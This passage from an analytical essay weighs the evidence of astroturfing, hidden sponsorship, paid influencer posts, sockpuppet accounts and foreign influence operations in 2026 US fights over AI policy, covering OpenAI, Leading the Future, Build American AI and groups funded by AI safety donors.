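The economist Thomas Lyon reviewed the coalition's website and told the Standard that it met the "classic definition" of astroturfing. The coalition only partly fits the definition Lyon published with Maxwell, which involves subsidising an existing ally, because OpenAI created a new body and asked existing groups to lend it their names. The coalition fits Walker's broader definition better.

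Gizmodo and Zukas both suggest that OpenAI might also want such a law because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs World, a company that sells age verification. This possible motive is not evidence that anyone concealed the sponsor.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future is harder to establish. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and had no view into its operations. It described the Brockmans' support as personal. It also said that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and should not astroturf.

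The best evidence against this account comes from Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister 501(c)(4). The group has drawn criticism for its supporter list, paid posts and links to anonymous accounts. On 3 May, Leamer told Transformer by text message that "four separate entities" funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. He added that Leading the Future funds Build American AI.

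Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Transformer has an interest in the dispute because its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from philanthropists who also fund AI safety work, but the messages are Leamer's own words.

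Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as people in Washington apparently often do. Obsolete, a newsletter written by a critic of OpenAI, quotes a policy strategist who says that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. If Leamer was using the same shorthand, he was careless and the company's denial was literally true. Brockman's money could still have reached Build American AI through the super PAC, which a denial of direct donations does not rule out. A bank record or a list of the four funders would settle the matter, but Transformer published neither.

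Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is a more direct link. He took part in early conversations about the project and advised on setting it up. Transformer reports that people in policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Lehane says that he is no longer involved and dislikes some of the group's tactics. His early role shows that he influenced how the network began, but not that he controlled what it did in 2026.

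Transformer also points to changes in the groups' positions. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, a stronger AI bill in Illinois, after OpenAI did. Leading the Future then endorsed New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, after spending millions opposing its sponsor, Alex Bores. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, another major backer of the network, had fought both bills, so the endorsements moved the network towards OpenAI and away from Andreessen Horowitz. This is suggestive, but Build American AI waited until the Illinois bill had passed, and a group may endorse a bill it has failed to stop just to look less extreme.

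Personal donations are an unreliable guide to a company's wishes. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that political giving by OpenAI employees aligned with Anthropic's side, but those gifts don't show that OpenAI secretly supports its rival's politics. A company president's $25 million donation is better evidence of the company's intentions than a researcher's donation, but on its own it doesn't show that the company is the sponsor.

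Build American AI's advertisements do not name the donors who paid for them, and some make the group's aims hard to recognise. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that one advert reads "Congress must act now", while a letter template on the group's website asks legislators to remove unnecessary regulations. The group therefore meets the hidden-sponsor test for any funders it has not named, even if OpenAI is not among them.

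### Anthropic and Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that works with two super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Anthropic announced its gift, so it is not hidden in the way an anonymous donor would be. But a voter who sees an ad from Defending Our Values has no obvious reason to connect it with an AI company. The same is true of ads from Leading the Future's partisan affiliates, Think Big and American Mission.

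| Group | Known source of money | What the public can't easily learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz | Whether personal donors act for their companies |
| Build American AI (501(c)(4)) | Leading the Future, according to Leamer | The names of the "four separate entities" and what each gave |
| Public First Action (501(c)(4)) | Anthropic | Any other donors who choose to stay anonymous |
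| Public First Action's super PACs | Public First Action | Who supplied the money that the nonprofit passes on |

Each network has backed winning candidates, but those wins are weak evidence of public support for its policies. Irwin, who covered the early 2026 primaries in Texas and North Carolina for Transformer, observed that Leading the Future was claiming sure winners as its own, while Public First was choosing candidates it liked and trying to help them win.

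### The donors behind AI safety groups

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has called the network that warns about AI's dangers the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, took up the accusation in September 2026. In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, traced Encode and another group, Guidelight, to donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Several of the movement's richest supporters have made preventing an AI catastrophe a priority.

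The critics have a serious argument. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for AI safety research, advocacy and fellowships that place technology specialists in Washington. A legislator might hear the same warning from a research institute, a campaign group and a former fellow on a committee's staff, and mistake it for three independent opinions when one donor has supported all three. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which could benefit from rules that cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

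Much of the funding evidence is public because donors publish it. Coefficient Giving lists grants on its website with their amounts and purposes. A critic who cites one of these grants has shown that a group receives money from a donor, but not that the funding was hidden. Such lists are incomplete because individuals can give privately. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, complained in 2025 that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding.

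A grants database has the same weakness as OpenAI's state filing. A student who joins a campaign, or a congressional aide who reads its letter, may never check the database. If the child safety coalition should have named OpenAI in its emails, AI safety groups should name their main funders too, to the people they recruit and lobby.

Personal connections are weaker evidence than grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. These ties are a good reason to ask whether the donor and the company coordinate, but they don't show that either decides what Encode says. Critics of Leading the Future also cite personal connections. Obsolete quotes Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, on Lehane's and Vlasto's earlier work together for a cryptocurrency super PAC.

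Showing that a funder directs a group would require more specific evidence: a plan for the group, a right to approve its positions, or instructions to its staff. The tobacco files contained such a plan for the National Smokers Alliance, but tracing Encode and Guidelight to their donors does not reveal one. Leamer's remark that funders "have a say" comes closer to evidence of direction than a grant or a marriage does, although Leading the Future disputes it.

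Calvin's reply to suspicions about Encode is that its staff believe in the cause. He told the San Francisco Standard that OpenAI seemed to find it hard to accept that they "actually care about this", a remark quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Sincerity is a good answer to a charge of false support, but openness about funding is a better defence against a charge of hidden sponsorship. Lyon and Maxwell's model showed that secret money can mislead an official even when it goes to sincere believers.

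Full disclosure would not solve the problem of concentration. If ten groups sign a letter and six of them depend on the same donor, the letter has fewer independent supporters than signatures. The six may all be sincere, but the donor's priorities helped determine which sincere people could afford an office and a lobbyist. It is useful to ask how many of the groups would survive if the donor left. The smokers' alliance closed its national operations after Philip Morris withdrew. Opposition to OpenAI's child safety measure extended beyond this network to privacy and children's organisations with long-standing causes of their own.

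### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out through the courts who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, was suing the company. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and several other small groups that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business. Encode had also supported Musk in the case.

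O'Leary, who signed the child safety coalition's filing the following January, said the main aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". She wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. Kwon said Encode's support for Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on", and that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit.

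Calvin disputed this account, writing that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public Encode had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, called the subpoenas "lawfare" and wrote that earlier reports had made them sound limited to possible links with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

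The public evidence of a link to Musk was weak. OpenAI suspected one partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. In October Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "still" curious whether Encode was working with its competitors, which suggests that the company had not found proof by then.

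OpenAI had some reason to ask who funded Encode, which had taken a side in a case brought by a competitor's owner. Payment records can reveal sponsors that public filings miss, and New York's investigators used subpoenas to expose the fake net-neutrality comments. But they were public officials investigating an apparent fraud, while OpenAI was demanding records from its critics. Questions about donors and their investments matched the company's stated purpose. A list of the journalists and congressional offices that Encode had spoken to would reveal much less about who paid it. A three-person organisation could reasonably see that demand as intimidation.

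## Accounts, paid posts and supporter lists in the AI policy fight

Funding records show where a group's money comes from, but not whether someone paid for a particular post, who runs an anonymous account, or how much the people on a supporter list care about the cause. Most of the published evidence on those questions concerns industry-funded groups, and it comes mainly from the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that it also runs the publication Model Republic. The Midas Project's reporting is sympathetic to AI safety groups, and at least one of its investigations began with a tip from Encode. Transformer also investigates these questions, and its publisher shares some donors with the AI safety movement. Web links and advertising records are valid evidence even when an opponent finds them, but these investigators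 have less reason to scrutinize the AI safety groups' own campaigns.

### Paid posts

The best evidence of disguised coordination concerns influencers. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, was invited to join a campaign for Build American AI and wrote about the offer in WIRED in May 2026. Her article, which Obsolete quotes, describes marketing agencies offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the goal was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's AI progress as a serious risk to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the campaign encouraged influencers to talk about jobs, data privacy and national security. Neither account establishes how many influencers accepted, or whether their videos named who paid for them.

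A larger set of posts came to light in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* used links to trace posts by more than 80 influencers on X to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and other responses. Each link sends the reader almost instantly through an address at mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Many of the final addresses contain the tag "urban_legend". Links that WIRED had tied to the company in 2022 used the same intermediate address, and a creator who admitted having a contract with Urban Legend had posted some of them. The company declined to comment.

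Tracking codes like these are better evidence than a set of similar posts, because they let a company count the clicks it owes money for. But they identify the middleman more reliably than the client. Urban Legend works for many clients, some with conflicting aims, and most of the 8,000 or so posts that Model Republic found had nothing to do with AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and their most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the Trump administration's policy on China and AI chips. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

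Most of the posts gave no sign that they were advertising. One was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, which ties the group to that campaign but not to the others. It would be odd for Build American AI to pay for attacks on OpenAI, because it is financed through a super PAC that OpenAI's president supports. Some campaigns suited Nvidia, the chipmaker, but that doesn't prove Nvidia paid for them. Some of the articles also look like paid work, since Trending Politics, a news site, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored.

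AI safety groups pay creators too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the British nonprofit ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and its sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Creators on a separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

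Green told the newspaper that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI's money evidently did not require him to share its view. The fellowship's quota covered workplace automation as well as catastrophe. This looks like looser control than instructing creators to present China as a threat, although a funder that chooses which creators to support may not need to write their scripts. The groups also discussed their spending openly with a reporter, but viewers will learn of a sponsor only if the video names it, and the Inquirer does not describe the labels on the videos.

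| Campaign | Did viewers learn of the payment and the payer? | Who controlled the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, through SM4 | Not established | The campaign set the theme; control over scripts is unclear |
| AI campaigns traced to Urban Legend | Mostly no; one post named Build American AI | Each campaign promoted a particular link; control over wording is unclear |
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | The group acknowledges paying; labels not established | Green, at least, kept his own opinion |
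| Future of Life Institute's projects | The group acknowledges paying; labels not established | The institute chose which projects to fund |

### A news site and two anonymous accounts

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named staff. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen almost certainly did not exist and that software had written most of the site. A detector classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code also contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft".

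Model Republic linked Acutus to Targeted Victory, a consultancy it places at the centre of Leading the Future's operation. Leading the Future replied that it had not known of the site until the article appeared. It said a vendor had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor. The coal industry group made a similar defence after Bonner & Associates forged its letters in 2009.

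The evidence on the anonymous accounts is weaker. Obsolete reports that Lorenz and The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" attacked people who warn about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman. The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' ventilation.

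If Build American AI or its contractors ran John Doomer, the account was a sockpuppet, meaning it used a false identity to hide who was speaking. It would also be especially harmful, because people associated with Leading the Future had blamed inflammatory language from AI's critics for the attacks on Altman, and their own side would have been producing that language.

But the accusation has grown stronger in the retelling. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the super PAC, says in its headline that Leading the Future paid for the posts, but its text only ties the accounts to "people connected to" the super PAC. It also says that almost everyone who amplified the content was affiliated with Leading the Future, and names Josh Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. That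 suggests the posts had a small and friendly audience, but it doesn't establish who wrote them, since people often share posts they didn't write.

Neither the newsletter nor Obsolete explains how the investigators made the connection, and neither quotes a reply from Build American AI about the accounts. Leading the Future's statement about its vendor was about Acutus, so it is not an admission about John Doomer. A contractor's invoice or login records would be much better evidence. Johnston also found pornographic bots boosting posts connected to groups that Leading the Future backs, but anyone, including an opponent, can buy that kind of boost.

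### The 500,000 supporters

Build American AI has advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and Leading the Future's leaders later put the number close to a million. Most of the names probably came from online ads, according to Transformer's analysis of Google and Meta advertising data. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. By early March 2026, they had received 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000. If the ads produced all of the first 500,000 names, each name cost a little over a dollar, and about one view in 20 to 24 led to a sign-up.

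Transformer accepts that many of the people on the list are real, and recruiting them through advertisements doesn't make them fake. It is less clear what they thought they were supporting. Someone who responded to the demand that Congress "act now" may have wanted stricter rules, but the group's letter template asked for fewer. Another ad invited people to back President Trump's call for a national standard, but Build American AI and its affiliates had never said what it should contain. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions.

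Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival Public First Action, calls the list "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. That goes further than the evidence, because the list may contain some committed supporters, though the total doesn't show how many. It would be more useful to know how many had written to a legislator, attended a meeting or stayed on the list after reading the group's policy.

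A list can influence politicians even if few of the people on it do anything. Transformer draws a comparison with Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The group graded candidates, set up local chapters and sent supporters to the Capitol at least four times. In Transformer's view, there was never a significant group of "crypto voters". But journalists who reported this had to mention Stand With Crypto's numbers as evidence to the contrary, and politicians who dismissed the group risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents.

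Polls avoid self-selection if the sample is good, and they give little support to the idea of a popular movement against AI rules. The Inquirer reports that most Americans favour government rules for AI. The Tech Oversight Project polled the districts of Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the two members of Congress behind a draft bill to override state AI safety laws. Majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risk. The group was campaigning against the bill, and its newsletter doesn't give the question wording or sample size, so its poll is weaker evidence than a neutral national poll.

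People can tell a pollster that they want AI rules without joining a group, writing a letter or changing their vote, so majority support in a poll doesn't show that there is a movement. They may also want rules for reasons that have little to do with the groups asking for them. The Seismic Foundation, a team of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is believable partly because it is unwelcome to the group that published it. An AI safety group that cites general support for regulation as support for halting work on superintelligence would make much the same mistake as Build American AI makes with its mailing list.

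### The weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) put the post's views at 173 million by late September. Critics quickly suggested that a campaign was behind the post.

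Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the movement's forecasts of doom, made the longest case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. According to a research group's reading of tax filings, he received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel admits the exact figure is "online gossip". He also notes 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has long advised people to join AI companies and change them from within.

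If these details are right, Coxon probably held his views before he worked on advanced AI, and the popular story of a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work is misleading. The details do not show that anyone directed his resignation. Goertzel infers this from the affiliations and the timing, though he concedes that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt". A scholarship four years earlier is weaker evidence of direction than the tobacco company's plan for the National Smokers Alliance.

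On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known AI safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The post is preserved on the Free Republic forum as SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026).

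It matters when DEY. started working with Coxon. He may well have needed help with his calls once his post had reached 100 million people, and hiring a publicist then would not make the post itself part of a campaign. If he denied having such help while he was receiving it, he misled the public about his publicity. The claim about Soares is more serious because it concerns planning before the post, but it rests on one anonymous source.

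In his best-known reply, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That is a good answer to the charge of a marketing stunt, but he gave it two weeks before Pirate Wires published its claims about DEY.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the chance of human extinction is too low to be worth discussing, offers a more modest explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, and Lambert suspects that he also told AI safety groups beforehand and asked them to spread the post. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination", says it is normal for such an announcement, and argues that nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely. His account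 fits the known facts without assuming that someone secretly directed events, though the advance request is a guess.

Obsolete argues that no astroturfing campaign could get 100 million views in a day. This is not a strong defence, because a planned announcement can reach a huge, genuine audience, and many of the people who saw the post may have disagreed with it.

Johnston made the same accusation against the other side. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts criticising AI safety advocates, identified dozens of accounts that promoted these criticisms, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and attacking METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Posts making each attack increased sharply after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had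 ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and other industry-linked groups. Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype.

The keywords selected for attacks on AI safety advocates, so the sample can't show what share of the whole debate the attackers made up, or whether the advocates' supporters were just as repetitive. A fair comparison would start with all the posts about Coxon, or a random sample of them, and apply the same measures to both sides.

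The shared timing has an obvious innocent explanation, since everyone was reacting to the same major news story. A crowd of unconnected people would produce a rise over several days, but not repeated matches within minutes. The same objection applies to Goertzel's argument about timing, and to the appearance of Daniel Kokotajlo, another prominent AI safety advocate, on Joe Rogan's podcast on the day of the resignation.

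Some of the accounts in Johnston's sample openly represent political groups or companies, so their posts are recognisable as lobbying. To show that someone directed the accounts, he would need evidence of shared instructions, payments or private messages. The Urban Legend links come closer to such evidence. Some of those campaigns promoted attacks on "AI doomers", so someone probably paid for part of the criticism, but we can't tell from this whether anyone paid for the posts in Johnston's sample, or who did.

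### Chinese accounts and local opposition to data centres

The clearest case of fake citizens in the AI debate was probably run from China. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a case study from the same report. Apparently fake accounts posted the results on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI believes the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The operators had also written reports on how to create believable everyday personalities and keep platforms from noticing that their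 accounts were connected.

If OpenAI is right, the operation meets all three tests for astroturfing. The company builds AI infrastructure and has an interest in discrediting its opponents, but unlike outside researchers, it could see the prompts. It also reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity, which weakens any larger accusation, though its summary gives no view counts.

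Some investors' suspicions go well beyond what OpenAI found. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the idea of China paying local American activists to oppose data centres is spreading among the Silicon Valley elite despite a lack of evidence. On the All-In podcast, the fund manager Gavin Baker said the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. OpenAI's findings concern people in China pretending to be Americans online, and don't cover payments to Americans who attend council meetings.

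The operators chose electricity prices because Americans were already worried about them. Fake accounts that copy a complaint can make it look more common than it is, but they don't make the original complainants insincere, just as millions of fake net-neutrality comments did not invalidate the genuine ones. Residents have also opposed data centres in local votes, where foreign X accounts can't take part. The Tech Oversight Project reports that 86% of voters in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, approved a permanent ban on data centres, though propaganda might have influenced some of them.
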